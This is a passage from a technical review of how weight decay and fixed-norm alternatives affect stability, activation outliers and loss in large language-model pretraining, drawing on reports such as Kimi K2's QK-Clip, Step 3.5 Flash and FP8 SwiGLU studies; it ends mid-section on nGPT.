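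Keeping the norm steady may matter more for low precision. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which studies training without a learning-rate schedule, warns that rapidly growing weight norms cause instability and problems in converting weights to low-precision formats. It recommends decay strong enough to keep the norms flat. At a constant learning rate, ordinary decay already does this, and the correction changes nothing.

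### Use in a frontier model

Constant decay is still the norm in large Muon runs with published settings. GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which have 355 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, all used a coefficient of about 0.1 and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, according to Apte's survey.

For Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens, Thinking Machines Lab instead made weight decay proportional to the square of the learning rate, using Muon as the optimizer. According to Apte, the company found that this kept the overall size of the weights stable across training runs of different lengths. This confirms the theory's prediction about the weights at about a thousand times the size of Apte's largest model, but it doesn't show that the schedule lowers the loss. Testing that would require a second run with constant decay.

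## Reports from large training runs: outputs that grow although weights are decayed

The equilibrium norm predicts the size of a typical weight, but not how large a layer's outputs will be for particular inputs. Between 2024 and 2026, several developers reported runs in which a few outputs grew to extreme sizes. Two of these runs, Kimi K2 and Step 3.5 Flash, used Muon with the usual decay coefficient of 0.1.

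These reports cover trillions of tokens, far more than any controlled experiment on decay. But each describes a single main run, with no counterpart trained without decay. Teams also tend to change several things at once. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delving into Muon and Beyond* that comparisons involving Muon often include query-key normalization, weight decay or other additions. The reports are therefore good evidence that decay can fail to keep outputs small, but weak evidence of what it contributed when training went well.

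### Attention logits in Kimi K2

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens in about 230,000 steps. The learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for the first 10 trillion tokens and then fell to a tenth of that. At these settings, the formula √(η/2λ) gives a typical weight of about 0.03, slightly smaller than in the worked example.

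In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. According to the Moonshot team, logits that large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence. The team says only that the trial used "vanilla Muon" and doesn't give a decay coefficient.

Jianlin Su's essay *QK-Clip* (2025) reports that weight decay alone was enough to control the logits in Moonlight, where the largest peaked at about 120, but not in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Stronger decay across the whole model would have hurt performance too much. The team tried stronger decay, or a lower learning rate, for the query and key matrices alone, but neither worked.

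Two common remedies were also unsuitable. A soft cap limits the logits before the softmax, but the team found that the raw logits kept growing. Normalizing queries and keys, which would have worked in ordinary attention, was not possible because Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention. This method saves memory by storing a compressed vector in place of the keys, so the trained model never computes the full keys when it generates text. Normalizing only the available parts kept the logits down but made the model much worse at handling long texts.

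### How QK-Clip rescales a head

Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, uses the logits themselves to decide when to shrink the weights. An attention block has many heads, each with its own queries and keys. During the forward pass, the software records the largest logit S in each head. After the optimizer has updated the weights, it checks whether S exceeded a threshold τ, which was 100 for Kimi K2. If so, it rescales that head's query and key weights:

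γ = τ/S

W_q ← √γ · W_q

W_k ← √γ · W_k

If the largest logit was 400, γ is 1/4 and both matrices shrink by half. Their product shrinks by a factor of four, so the logit falls to about 100. The clipping happens after the forward and backward passes, so it does not change the current step's computation.

QK-Clip needs one adjustment for latent attention, where each query and key has a part that encodes content and a part that encodes position. All heads share the position part of the key, so rescaling it for one head would affect the others. QK-Clip therefore leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the position part of the query by the full γ.

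The first version rescaled every head in a layer according to the layer's largest logit, although only a few heads had growing logits. Each clip also shrank the other heads, which had no growth to offset it, and repeated clipping could have driven them towards zero. Moonshot therefore switched to a separate scaling factor for each head.

Unlike weight decay, QK-Clip acts only on the affected heads and immediately shrinks them as much as necessary. It also appears harmless. In a pair of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, even a threshold of 30 hardly changed the loss.

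### Why decay was too slow

According to Su, logits in the main run began to exceed 100 after about 7,000 steps. Decay removed 0.002% of each weight per step, so it could have shrunk a weight by only about 13% in that time. Muon can enlarge a matrix much faster. In a matrix whose longer side equals the model's width of 7,168, a singular value that every update increased would have grown by about 22 over the same period, even after decay. Real updates are not that consistent, but the logits can become extreme if the updates to just a few heads are close to it.

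QK-Clip acted on 12.7% of the heads (roughly 500 of 3,904) at least once during the first 70,000 steps. After that, every head stayed below the threshold, so QK-Clip never acted again. The training loss never spiked.

Su credits weight decay with the later fall in the logits. The timing is consistent with this, because by step 70,000 decay had removed about three quarters of what the earliest updates had contributed. The learning rate stayed at its peak until about step 149,000, so the schedule cannot explain the fall. But the equilibrium calculation predicts only that weights stop growing, not that logits decline. Without a second run, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from decay rather than from other changes in the model as it learned.

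Other developers have since adopted QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using it to limit the same growth under Muon, with a modified attention kernel that outputs each head's largest logit with almost no overhead.

Large logits can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and widely used model. More than two dozen heads had logits above 100. Learned biases added to the queries and keys produced these values, so decaying the weight matrices would not have removed them. During fine-tuning, the largest logit changed by no more than 1% with either AdamW or Muon, and clipping was unnecessary.

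### Is Muon more prone to large logits?

Moonshot saw exploding logits more often with Muon than with AdamW. The team hypothesizes that Muon's updates, which have equal singular values, act in every direction available to the matrix, while AdamW's concentrate on a few. A Muon update would therefore be more likely to align with a direction in which the weights are already large and increase them further.

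The argument is incomplete. Moonshot scales Muon's updates to about the same RMS as AdamW's, and an update with equal singular values has the smallest spectral norm possible for its RMS. An AdamW update that aligns with a strong direction can therefore enlarge it more than a Muon update can. For the hypothesis to hold, Muon's updates would have to align with strong directions often enough to make up for their smaller effect. The team found that Moonlight's singular values were more evenly spread when it was trained with Muon, but this doesn't show whether the updates align that often. Very large logits also aren't unique to Muon, since Su found them in DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with an Adam-type optimizer.

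### Step 3.5 Flash and rounding inside the optimizer

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company StepFun with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. StepFun pretrained it on about 17 trillion tokens using Muon, with λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.00025. The model normalizes queries and keys, so its logits cannot grow the way they did in Kimi K2. The loss spiked only once, briefly, but the team's detailed monitoring revealed problems that were not visible in the loss.

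In StepFun's early experiments, the loss sometimes jumped and never recovered. Restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the jump, which suggested a numerical cause. StepFun had replaced Muon's usual iteration for equalizing singular values with a faster one, Polar Express. Simulations showed that in bf16, accumulated rounding errors could occasionally produce extreme values partway through the iteration. StepFun switched only this calculation to fp16, and the jumps did not return.

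In this failure, bf16 rounding destabilized a Muon run. The iteration starts from singular values of at most about one, so fp16's limited range is sufficient and its finer spacing reduces the rounding error. Stronger weight decay could not have prevented the failure, because the error does not depend on the size of the weights.

### Experts that drown out the rest of the model

The other problem developed slowly, in the deeper layers. In each affected layer, the outputs of one or two of the 288 routed experts grew rapidly while the median expert's outputs stayed the same. The problem was worst in the last layer and did not show in the training loss.

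StepFun traced the largest outputs to tokens that begin very common two-token sequences. With so many experts, one of them can specialize in a single such pair and predict its second token almost with certainty. The final normalization then gives the model a reason to enlarge that expert's output. If v is the expert's output direction, c its size and h the sum of everything else in the residual stream, then

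norm(c·v + h) → norm(v) as c grows

When c is large enough, the rest of the model no longer affects the prediction. Normalization does not limit the ratio between one expert and everything else, and training can increase that ratio as long as doing so lowers the loss.

The experts produced large outputs without unusually large weights. StepFun writes that gated units can produce large outputs "even when the weight decay effectively suppresses the weight norms". In these experts, the two vectors that the gated unit multiplies, g(W_gate x) and W_up x, had ordinary norms, but their entry-by-entry product was extreme because both vectors had most of their magnitude in the same few coordinates.

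Suppose two vectors, each with 1,024 entries and a norm of 32, are multiplied elementwise. If all entries equal 1, the product is also all ones and has a norm of 32. If each vector instead has a single nonzero entry of 32, in the same position, the product has a single nonzero entry of 1,024. Its norm is 32 times larger, although the vectors' norms are the same as before. Weight matrices with the same overall norm can produce either result, depending on how their weights are distributed among rows. The stable weight norms that Thinking Machines Lab found in Inkling therefore do not guarantee stable outputs.

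StepFun also blames Muon. The gradients of such an expert keep pointing in the same few directions, and Muon applies them at full strength even when they become tiny. AdamW's constant ε, at its usual setting, would dampen such gradients only if they were extremely small. StepFun reports no comparison with AdamW.

### Why StepFun clipped activations instead of weights

StepFun compared training without clipping to two remedies. Weight clipping worked much like QK-Clip. If the largest output of an expert matrix W exceeded a threshold, the team scaled the whole matrix down:

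W ← W · τ / max‖Wx‖

Activation clipping left the weights alone and cut off extreme entries inside the expert, just before the last matrix.

The training loss was the same in all three cases. In the last layer, however, weight clipping only delayed the growth, while activation clipping kept the largest outputs bounded. According to the team's analysis, weight clipping scales a matrix down without changing the relative sizes of its entries, so the gate and up vectors still concentrate on the same coordinates and their product can grow again as training continues. Activation clipping limits the product directly, and normal activations are rarely large enough to be clipped.

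The comparison is not quite fair to weight clipping, because StepFun applied it to saved checkpoints, not after every step as QK-Clip does. Continuous weight clipping might have worked, but it would have to keep counteracting the expert's growth, because that growth would still be beneficial in training. Clipping activations removes most of the benefit.

### Alignment in FP8 training

*Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported similar growth in a model without experts, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters trained using an Adam-type optimizer. Training extended to 2 trillion tokens, whereas previous FP8 experiments had stopped at about 100 billion. The loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens in FP8 but not in bf16, so a shorter test would have missed the problem.

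The cause was the gated unit, which in Llama is SwiGLU. For an input x, one of its entries is

(w₁·x)(w₂·x) · σ(w₂·x)

where w₁ and w₂ are matching rows of W_up and W_gate, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. When w₂·x is large and positive, σ is close to 1, which gives aligned rows the quadratic growth described earlier. In a channel that produced outliers, the two rows were almost unrelated early on, but their correlation rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens. Their norms increased as well.

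FP8 was especially vulnerable because the software chose each scaling factor from the values in previous steps. A sudden outlier therefore exceeded the format's range. When Fishman and colleagues left only the SwiGLU output in higher precision, the model trained normally. This result is much stronger evidence of where the FP8 run failed than the correlation alone.

Smooth-SwiGLU keeps the speed of FP8 by scaling down one of SwiGLU's two factors before conversion to FP8 and reversing the scaling after the next matrix multiplication. With it, the FP8 model matched the bf16 model on benchmarks and trained up to 34% faster.

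### The argument that decay causes the alignment

Fishman and colleagues link the alignment to weight decay through an L2 penalty, (μ/2)(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²). Intuitively, aligned weights produce a large output with the smallest penalty. To get an output of 100 from an input of length 1, both vectors can point along the input with length 10, for a sum of squares of 200. Lengths of 20 and 5 give the same output but a sum of 425. Any component of either vector perpendicular to the input adds to the penalty without adding to the output.

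Their proof considers a point where training has converged and σ is almost constant near every input. There, the gradient of the loss must cancel the penalty, which gives

w₁ = A·w₂ and w₂ = A·w₁

Both equations contain the same symmetric matrix A, which depends on the inputs and the errors. It follows that w₁ = A²·w₁, and Fishman and colleagues conclude that w₁ must equal w₂ or −w₂.

That last step needs a further condition, because the equations allow complete alignment without forcing it. For example, if A multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by −1, then w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1) satisfy both equations but are perpendicular.

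The proof also does not apply directly to AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient differently, so the two equations no longer share one symmetric matrix. And a language model does not converge to a fixed point midway through training.

The measured alignment does not depend on the proof, and Dong and colleagues saw the same trend in their NVFP4 study. But neither group trained a comparison model without decay. The specialized experts in Step 3.5 Flash suggest another cause for the alignment, because aligned gate and up vectors helped them make near-certain predictions, with or without a penalty on the weights.

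Even if weight decay encourages alignment, reducing it would not fix the outliers. Fishman and colleagues point out that a weak penalty still aligns the rows but lets them grow larger, which makes the outliers worse.

### A quadratic activation that remained stable

Quadratic growth like SwiGLU's does not always make FP8 training fail. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with AdamW on 420 billion tokens without divergence. The model's activation function, xIELU, is also quadratic for large inputs. It has no separate gate, so it squares a single number and needs no alignment. This run also did more of its arithmetic in FP8 than Fishman and colleagues' runs did, including the matrix multiplications in attention.

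The rest of the architecture differed. The model normalizes the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, instead of normalizing the block's input. It also normalizes queries and keys, using a fixed scale instead of learned factors. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that SwiGLU alone does not fully explain late divergence. Their result doesn't contradict the intervention by Fishman and colleagues, because one architecture can fail at its quadratic unit while another uses such a unit safely.

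Their other runs point to further sources of growth. With attention in FP8, every existing architecture they tested diverged within 20 billion tokens, including a Llama 3 model with Smooth-SwiGLU. In one model without gated units, the learned factors in the query-key normalization, which are usually exempt from decay, exploded. Adding an L2 penalty delayed the divergence, but fixing the factors at a constant value worked better. The model then trained stably for about 42 billion tokens, but diverged when the learning rate began to fall. Normalizing the block outputs solved that problem.

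They tracked outliers by kurtosis, which measures how much of a vector's size comes from a few entries. In its usual form without centring, it is

mean(x⁴) / mean(x²)²

Kurtosis, as used here, is 1 if all entries have the same magnitude and n if only one of n entries is nonzero. In a failing run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values became abnormal after about 3 billion tokens. The gradient norm did not spike consistently until about 12 billion tokens, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion. StepFun likewise recommends monitoring the ratio of the largest expert output to the median. Weight norms and the loss can both look normal until late in such a failure.

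### Massive activations under different decay coefficients

None of these large runs varied the decay coefficient and measured the outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) did so in a 51-million-parameter model. Massive activations are values in a few coordinates of the residual stream that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical value, nearly always at one token, often the first in the text. Many attention heads attend to this token when no other token is useful.

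They trained the model with AdamW for 40,000 steps on 2 billion tokens. Near the peak in activations, they split the run in two, one with weight decay and one without, and continued for 8,000 steps with the same data and optimizer state. Without decay, the median activation at this token kept rising. With λ = 0.1, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal learning-rate schedule. This controlled comparison shows that decay ended the growth in typical activations. The largest single activation was noisier and only levelled off at a constant learning rate.

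They also trained with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger decay made the largest activation peak earlier and lower, with a peak size of roughly

m_peak ∝ λ^(−1/2)

Raising λ eightfold, from the lowest value to the highest, therefore reduces the peak to about 35% of its original value. Without decay, no peak appeared during the run.

McClendon and colleagues attribute the exponent to a balance between decay and the growth of the weights that write to the coordinate. They assume that the optimizer's outward push follows a power law in the activation's size, and the measured peaks imply that it weakens as 1/m. The noise model used earlier for the equilibrium norm gives the same exponent without any fitting, since √(η/2λ) is proportional to λ^(−1/2). It also predicts that the weights grow with the square root of the number of steps before reaching the balance, as the measured weights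 did. Ordinary gradient noise may therefore explain much of the pattern, though four coefficients in one small model are not enough to rule out other explanations.

At λ = 0.1, the activation shrank by about 19% after the peak, although the norm of the writing weights grew by 6%, from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues did not find out why the weights and activations moved in opposite directions. StepFun saw the reverse, and in both cases the weight norm was a poor predictor of the output.

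### Does decay cause outliers or limit them?

According to the SwiGLU paper, weight decay encourages the alignment that causes outliers, while the massive activations paper reports that stronger decay makes outliers smaller. The latter's subtitle includes "weight-decay-driven growth", but in its experiments, growth continued without decay and stopped when decay was used.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the direction of the weights and the other their size. A penalty can favour aligned rows while keeping them short. If both rows of an aligned SwiGLU unit shrink as λ^(−1/2), their product shrinks as 1/λ, so doubling the decay coefficient halves the outlier. Weaker decay would make the outlier larger for as long as the rows stay aligned. It is still unknown what happens to the alignment with no decay at all. Finding out would take a long run without decay that tracks the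 rows as well as the loss. McClendon and colleagues measured the residual stream, not the products inside gated units, so their sweep can't be used to settle this.

This reasoning assumes that decay has time to act. In Kimi K2, the logits grew within 7,000 steps, while decay at λ = 0.1 took about 50,000 steps to remove most of an old update. Su's attempts to use stronger decay on the query and key matrices failed, which suggests that a practical increase in λ did not speed up decay enough.

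In block-scaled formats, rounding error depends more on an outlier's ratio to its neighbouring values than on its size, so a smaller outlier does not always mean a smaller error. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but its ratio to the median kept rising, to about 400, because the median fell faster. McClendon and colleagues saw the same concentration in Pythia-410m, a public 410-million-parameter model trained with λ = 0.01, where the three largest coordinates grew from 55% to 99% of the token's squared norm between steps 16,000 and 143,000. The learned normalization factors partly offset this before the next matrix multiplication. In the small model, the factor was 0.69 for the largest coordinate and about 1.25 for a typical one, which reduces a ratio of 400 to about 220.

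## Experiments in which decay causes instability or is replaced by a fixed norm

In McClendon and colleagues' sweep, stronger decay lowered the peak of the massive activations. But developers can't raise λ indefinitely, because weights that are too small can also destabilize training, even with exact arithmetic. Some teams set the size of the weights directly instead of choosing λ, and their results help show how much of decay's benefit comes from controlling that size.

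### How shrinking weights can cause loss spikes

Gradient descent becomes unstable when the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate η. On the loss (a/2)w², where a is the curvature, each step multiplies w by (1 − ηa). If a is larger than 2/η, the step overshoots the minimum and leaves w farther from it than before. In a network with many weights, the same limit applies to the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

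Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, connect this limit to weight decay. If the loss does not depend on the scale of a group of weights u, the curvature rises even faster than the gradient as the weights shrink. For any positive c,

curvature at cu = (1/c²) · curvature at u

Halving the weights therefore doubles the gradient but quadruples the curvature. Li and colleagues prove that the sharpness of the whole network is at least as high as that of this group. Setting the group's sharpness equal to 2/η gives the smallest norm at which training can be stable:

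‖u‖_min = √(ηρ/2), with ρ = ‖u‖² · sharpness

The quantity ρ stays the same if u changes only in length.

Decay does not always push weights below this limit, because updates also lengthen them. In plain gradient descent, growth and decay balance when

‖u‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ)

where g is the size the gradient would have at a weight norm of one. Once a network fits its training data well, g approaches zero and so does this balance point. The weights then keep shrinking until training becomes unstable. AdamW and Muon are less exposed to this kind of collapse, because their updates do not shrink with the gradients. Only strong decay makes their equilibrium norm very small.

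### Tests in small networks and a 187-million-parameter transformer

Li and colleagues first trained small fully connected networks to recognize handwritten digits. Stronger decay caused larger loss spikes in networks with batch or layer normalization, but not in those without normalization.

To test whether the weight norm predicts the spikes, they then replaced the sharpness in the formula with the curvature along the gradient, which determines whether the next step raises the loss. Across 100 random seeds per setting, 606 of 615 spikes came after a layer's norm had fallen below its predicted limit, with no false alarms.

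These numbers confirm that the loss spikes when the curvature along the gradient is too high, but not that shrinking weights made it high. The limit depends on the current curvature, and if ρ comes from the current weights, the weight norm cancels out and the condition ‖u‖ < √(ηρ/2) simplifies to curvature > 2/η. A second experiment is more convincing evidence that shrinking weights are responsible. Applying decay only to the output layer, which has no normalization after it, eliminated the pronounced spikes even at high learning rates and with strong decay.

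In a 187-million-parameter transformer trained with AdamW on 100 billion tokens, the loss spiked more often with a weight decay coefficient of 0.5 or 1 than without decay. Exempting the feed-forward matrices from decay made spikes less frequent and lowered the loss. Li and colleagues chose these matrices because, in a smaller model, the direction of highest curvature lay mostly within them.

These coefficients are five and ten times the usual 0.1, which the experiments did not include. The formula for rotational equilibrium implies that each update at λ = 1 turns the weights about three times as far as at λ = 0.1. The spikes may therefore be due only to an effective learning rate that was too high, and they are weak evidence about runs with ordinary decay.

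Li and colleagues also compared the normalization designs Pre-LayerNorm, Post-LayerNorm, Sandwich-Norm, RMSNorm and DeepNorm. Stronger decay caused more frequent spikes in all five, across several random seeds. But the task was tiny, requiring a four-layer transformer to read nine tokens and output the one that followed the token "3". Each training step used all 1,800 training sequences. Li and colleagues do not claim that their stability limit applies to transformers, because residual connections break exact scale invariance.

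### When decay makes the loss flatter

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that weight decay had a stabilizing effect in small image classifiers. They used plain gradient descent on 5,000 images, with all the images in every step. In this kind of training, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around that value, which is called the edge of stability.

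Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every network tested. In convolutional networks, it also damped the later oscillations. In a two-layer ReLU network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, sharpness levelled off at about 80, below the 99.98 predicted by the standard formula, 2/η − λ. Results were consistent across six random seeds.

Their explanation is that decay moves all the weights towards zero, which can itself change the sharpness. If θ is the vector of all weights, S the sharpness and ∇S its gradient, then each step changes S by approximately

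ΔS = η(α − λ θ·∇S)

where α is the rate at which following the loss gradient raises the sharpness. If θ·∇S is positive, decay lowers the sharpness, and with a large enough λ it can stop the rise before S reaches 2/η. Saether and colleagues measured both terms during training. With strong decay, the decay term overtook α early in the two-layer network, but it never did so in the convolutional network while sharpness was rising.

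The same formula reconciles this result with the loss spikes that Li and colleagues observed. In a fully scale-invariant network, S is proportional to 1/‖θ‖², so θ·∇S equals −2S and decay raises the sharpness. In a plain ReLU network, smaller weights generally make the output less sensitive to further changes in them, so decay lowers the sharpness. In both studies, decay affects stability through curvature, and the direction of the effect depends on the architecture. Transformers contain both kinds of weights, so neither study predicts the net effect in a large language model.

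Papers differ on how far to trust 2/η as the sharpness threshold for stable training. In the two-layer network, individual steps often raised the loss even at a sharpness of 80, although the loss kept falling overall. Saether and colleagues conclude that sharpness below 2/η does not prove that training is stable.

### Exempting normalization factors and embeddings

Developers disagree about whether to decay the learned factors in normalization layers, also called scale vectors. A Llama model with a billion parameters has only 80,640 of these factors, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that removing them from a 120-million-parameter model raised its loss by 0.028, or by 0.015 after retuning the learning rate. They argue that whether to decay the factors should depend on where they are in the model.

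Decaying the normalization factors helps when a weight matrix directly follows them, as at the entrance of a block. The matrix could absorb these factors, so they add nothing to what the model can compute. Doubling the factors and halving the matrix leaves the output unchanged. If decay acts only on the matrix, training can shrink the matrix and grow the factors without changing the output. Wang and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that the factors then grow without limit, and the sharpness grows with them. Decaying both the matrix and the factors keeps the factors bounded. The proof uses plain stochastic gradient descent, but it is consistent with Moonshot's report that decaying the normalization factors was crucial for Moonlight's stability.

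Decay hurts when no matrix directly follows the factors, as when a layer normalizes queries, keys or a block's output. The factors then determine the size of the result, and shrinking a block's output weakens it relative to the residual stream. In Gemma-style models with 500 million parameters, trained with Muon on 10 and 50 billion tokens, decay improved the loss when applied to factors directly followed by a matrix and worsened it when applied to the others.

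In Hernández-Cano and colleagues' FP8 experiments, the factors that scale queries and keys exploded, and holding them constant worked better than penalizing them. A developer who exempts these factors from weight decay may therefore need another way to limit them when training in low precision.

Decay raises similar concerns for embeddings. Because the first block normalizes the residual stream, an embedding that shrinks receives larger gradients. Decay shrinks every embedding at every step, but a rare token's embedding receives a new gradient only when that token appears in the batch, so during long gaps its vector shrinks for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) fix the norms of a transformer's attention and feed-forward matrices but leave embeddings and normalization factors free,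 because the size of these parameters can carry information.

### Fixing the norm with a projection step

The method of Wen and colleagues, called Hyperball, works with any optimizer. It records each matrix's initial norm R. At every step, the optimizer computes its usual update U, and Hyperball then does the following:

V = R · U/‖U‖

W′ = W − ηV

W ← R · W′/‖W′‖

The first line gives the update a fixed size, the second applies it, and the third projects the result back to norm R. If V is perpendicular to W, the weights turn by almost exactly η radians. The learning rate therefore directly sets the relative size of each update from the first step, whereas under decay the weights first have to settle.

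Adding decay to this procedure has almost no effect. Shrinking W by (1 − ηλ) before the update gives the same final direction as raising the learning rate from η to η/(1 − ηλ), an increase of 0.1% when η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. An and colleagues confirmed this with MACRO, their fixed-norm variant of Muon. Adding decay changed MACRO's loss by at most 0.001, while ordinary Muon remained sensitive to λ.

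With the initialization that Wen and colleagues use, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix keeps an RMS of 1/64 (about 0.016), about a third of the weight size estimated in the worked example with decay. As with decay, small weights alone do not guarantee small outputs.

In practice, layer outputs do not seem to grow too large. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) introduces HyperP, a set of rules for setting the learning rate of fixed-norm Muon at different model sizes. The RMS of layer outputs and the activation outliers stayed bounded and did not increase with compute. At the largest budget, 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, HyperP was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong Muon baseline, with a learning rate tuned only on the smallest model.

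### Comparisons with weight decay

Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks in larger models, and Wen and colleagues designed Hyperball to preserve it. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed about 10% more tokens to match Muon with decay, and 20–30% more to match Muon with Hyperball. The gap widened in longer runs. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The two runs differed in both optimizer and norm control, and both used hand-picked settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the fixed norm.

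Hyperball also required less retuning of the learning rate. Its best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across models with 4 to 512 layers, compared with about 3 for AdamW and about 4 for decayed Muon.

However, on a public benchmark that fixes the model and data, Hyperball clearly helped only Adam. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach a loss of about 3.28, with the loss reached in brackets. NorMuon is a variant of Muon that also rescales each row of the update.

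| Base optimizer | With weight decay | With Hyperball |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 (3.2790) | 4,875 (3.2741) |
| Muon | 3,325 (3.2790) | 3,325 (3.2782) |
| NorMuon | 3,250 (3.2789) | 3,250 (3.2778) |

For Muon and NorMuon, whose baselines came from a competitive benchmark, the differences are about 0.001. A well-tuned decay coefficient can evidently nearly match a fixed norm in a short run.

An and colleagues found that MACRO had a small but consistent advantage over Muon in longer runs, with 40 tokens per parameter and five seeds. Validation perplexity fell from 20.72 with Muon to 20.58 with MACRO at 240 million parameters, and from 12.99 to 12.85 at 1.2 billion. Each difference corresponds to about 0.01 or less in loss. FSO, a more complicated algorithm that also fixes the norm of each matrix, did worse than Muon at the smaller size, with a perplexity of 20.98.

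The choice of norm affects speed. When MACRO fixed the sum of squared entries, it took 1.6% more time than Muon. Fixing the spectral norm takes longer because the software has to find the largest singular value. SSO, which does this, used only 14% of the processors' peak speed for useful computation, compared with 39% for the faster version of MACRO, though SSO's code was not specially optimized.

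### Weight size or step size?

These results could mean that small weights are better, or that step size relative to the weights matters more. An and colleagues varied the fixed norm and scaled the updates in proportion. At 600 million parameters, making the weights five times the default size changed MACRO's perplexity only from 15.30 to 15.33. The learned normalization factors were smaller when the norm was larger, which compensated for much of the difference. The exact weight size hardly mattered, at least with normalization and high-precision master weights.

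Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, tested the role of step size. They recorded how far each step of fixed-norm Muon turned the weights, adjusted for the size of the update. They then trained Muon with decay, choosing its learning rate at every step to match these measurements, and the loss curve largely followed that of the fixed-norm run. The reverse experiment, which matched fixed-norm Muon to a run with decay, also worked, so most of the difference between the two methods came from their effective learning rates.

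This also explains why fixed-norm Muon starts more slowly and catches up later, much as decayed runs do against undecayed ones.

Xiao and colleagues tried to remove this early disadvantage by lowering the learning rate faster:

η(t) = η₀(1 − (t/T)^0.4)

Here T is the total number of steps. With this schedule, which cuts the learning rate by 40% in the first tenth of training, fixed-norm Muon reached the benchmark's target loss in 3,150 steps. With more aggressive schedules, fixed-norm Muon pulled ahead early, but Muon with decay later overtook it. Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that a fixed norm is better throughout training.

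Part of Hyperball's advantage may come from the baseline's relative-step schedule. With a fixed norm, but not with constant decay, the relative step falls in proportion to the learning rate. The corrected decay in Muon-SW also does this, without fixing the norm. Wen and colleagues compared Hyperball with constant decay, so it is unclear how much a fixed norm would improve on well-tuned corrected decay.

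These experiments support a conclusion about what decay does more strongly than they support any particular replacement. If models train at least as well with a fixed weight norm, the continual pull towards zero is not itself necessary. Much of decay's benefit must then come from controlling the size of the weights and the size of the updates relative to them.

### Learning row lengths separately

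Muown, the optimizer of Lion and colleagues, controls the length of each row of a matrix instead of the norm of the whole matrix. It represents row i of W as

W_i = g_i · R_i/‖R_i‖

where g_i is the row's length and R_i determines its direction. Muon updates the matrix R, and Adam updates the lengths. The gradient for each R_i excludes the part that would only lengthen or shorten the row, so g_i alone determines the row's size in the network. The lengths can still grow if that lowers the loss, but the steady drift in spectral norm that Lion and colleagues saw with Muon disappears.

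The table gives validation perplexity at the best stable learning rate tested for each method.

| Parameters | Muon, λ = 0.1 | Muon, no decay | Muown, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 14.37 | 14.40 | 14.13 |
| 1 billion | 12.27 | 12.20 | 11.90 |
| 2.7 billion | 9.96 | 9.82 | 9.57 |

Muown's lead over the best Muon run is equivalent to a loss difference of 0.017 to 0.026. Muown also tolerated higher learning rates. At a rate of 0.004, the 500-million-parameter model still reached 14.13 with Muown, while Muon averaged 88.15 without decay and 28.37 with it. The Muon results with decay showed huge variation between seeds.

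In a sweep of five decay coefficients at 124 million parameters, decay clearly helped Muon, with the best result at λ = 0.1, but did not significantly help Muown. In the two largest models, decay made Muon worse. Lion and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for the large models from the small-model sweep, so a different coefficient might have helped. They also trained each large model with only one seed. These runs used at most 53 billion tokens, roughly the compute-optimal amount for the largest model. Arefin and colleagues also found almost no benefit from constant decay in large runs with a similar ratio of tokens to parameters.

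Muown complicates the conclusion that decay works mainly by keeping relative steps large. Without decay, nothing steadily shortens the rows of R, so they should grow longer and turn more slowly, as the weights do in Muon without decay. Muown still outperformed Muon with decay. Its advantage may come from controlling the row lengths that the network actually uses, or from giving those lengths their own optimizer. Lion and colleagues also measured less gradient noise with the new representation. None of their experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

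Muown added about 1.5% to the time per step when every processor repeated the optimizer's work, and no measurable time when the processors split the work. It cannot handle rows that start at exactly zero, because they have no direction. Some architectures initialize the last matrix of each block to zero, so developers have to change the initialization or exclude those matrices from Muown.

### nGPT at 30 billion parameters

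The normalized transformer, nGPT, fixes the length of every row or column in its main matrices, including the embeddings. It also normalizes the residual stream after each block. If h is the stream and b the normalized output of a block, the update is

h ← norm(h + α(b − h))

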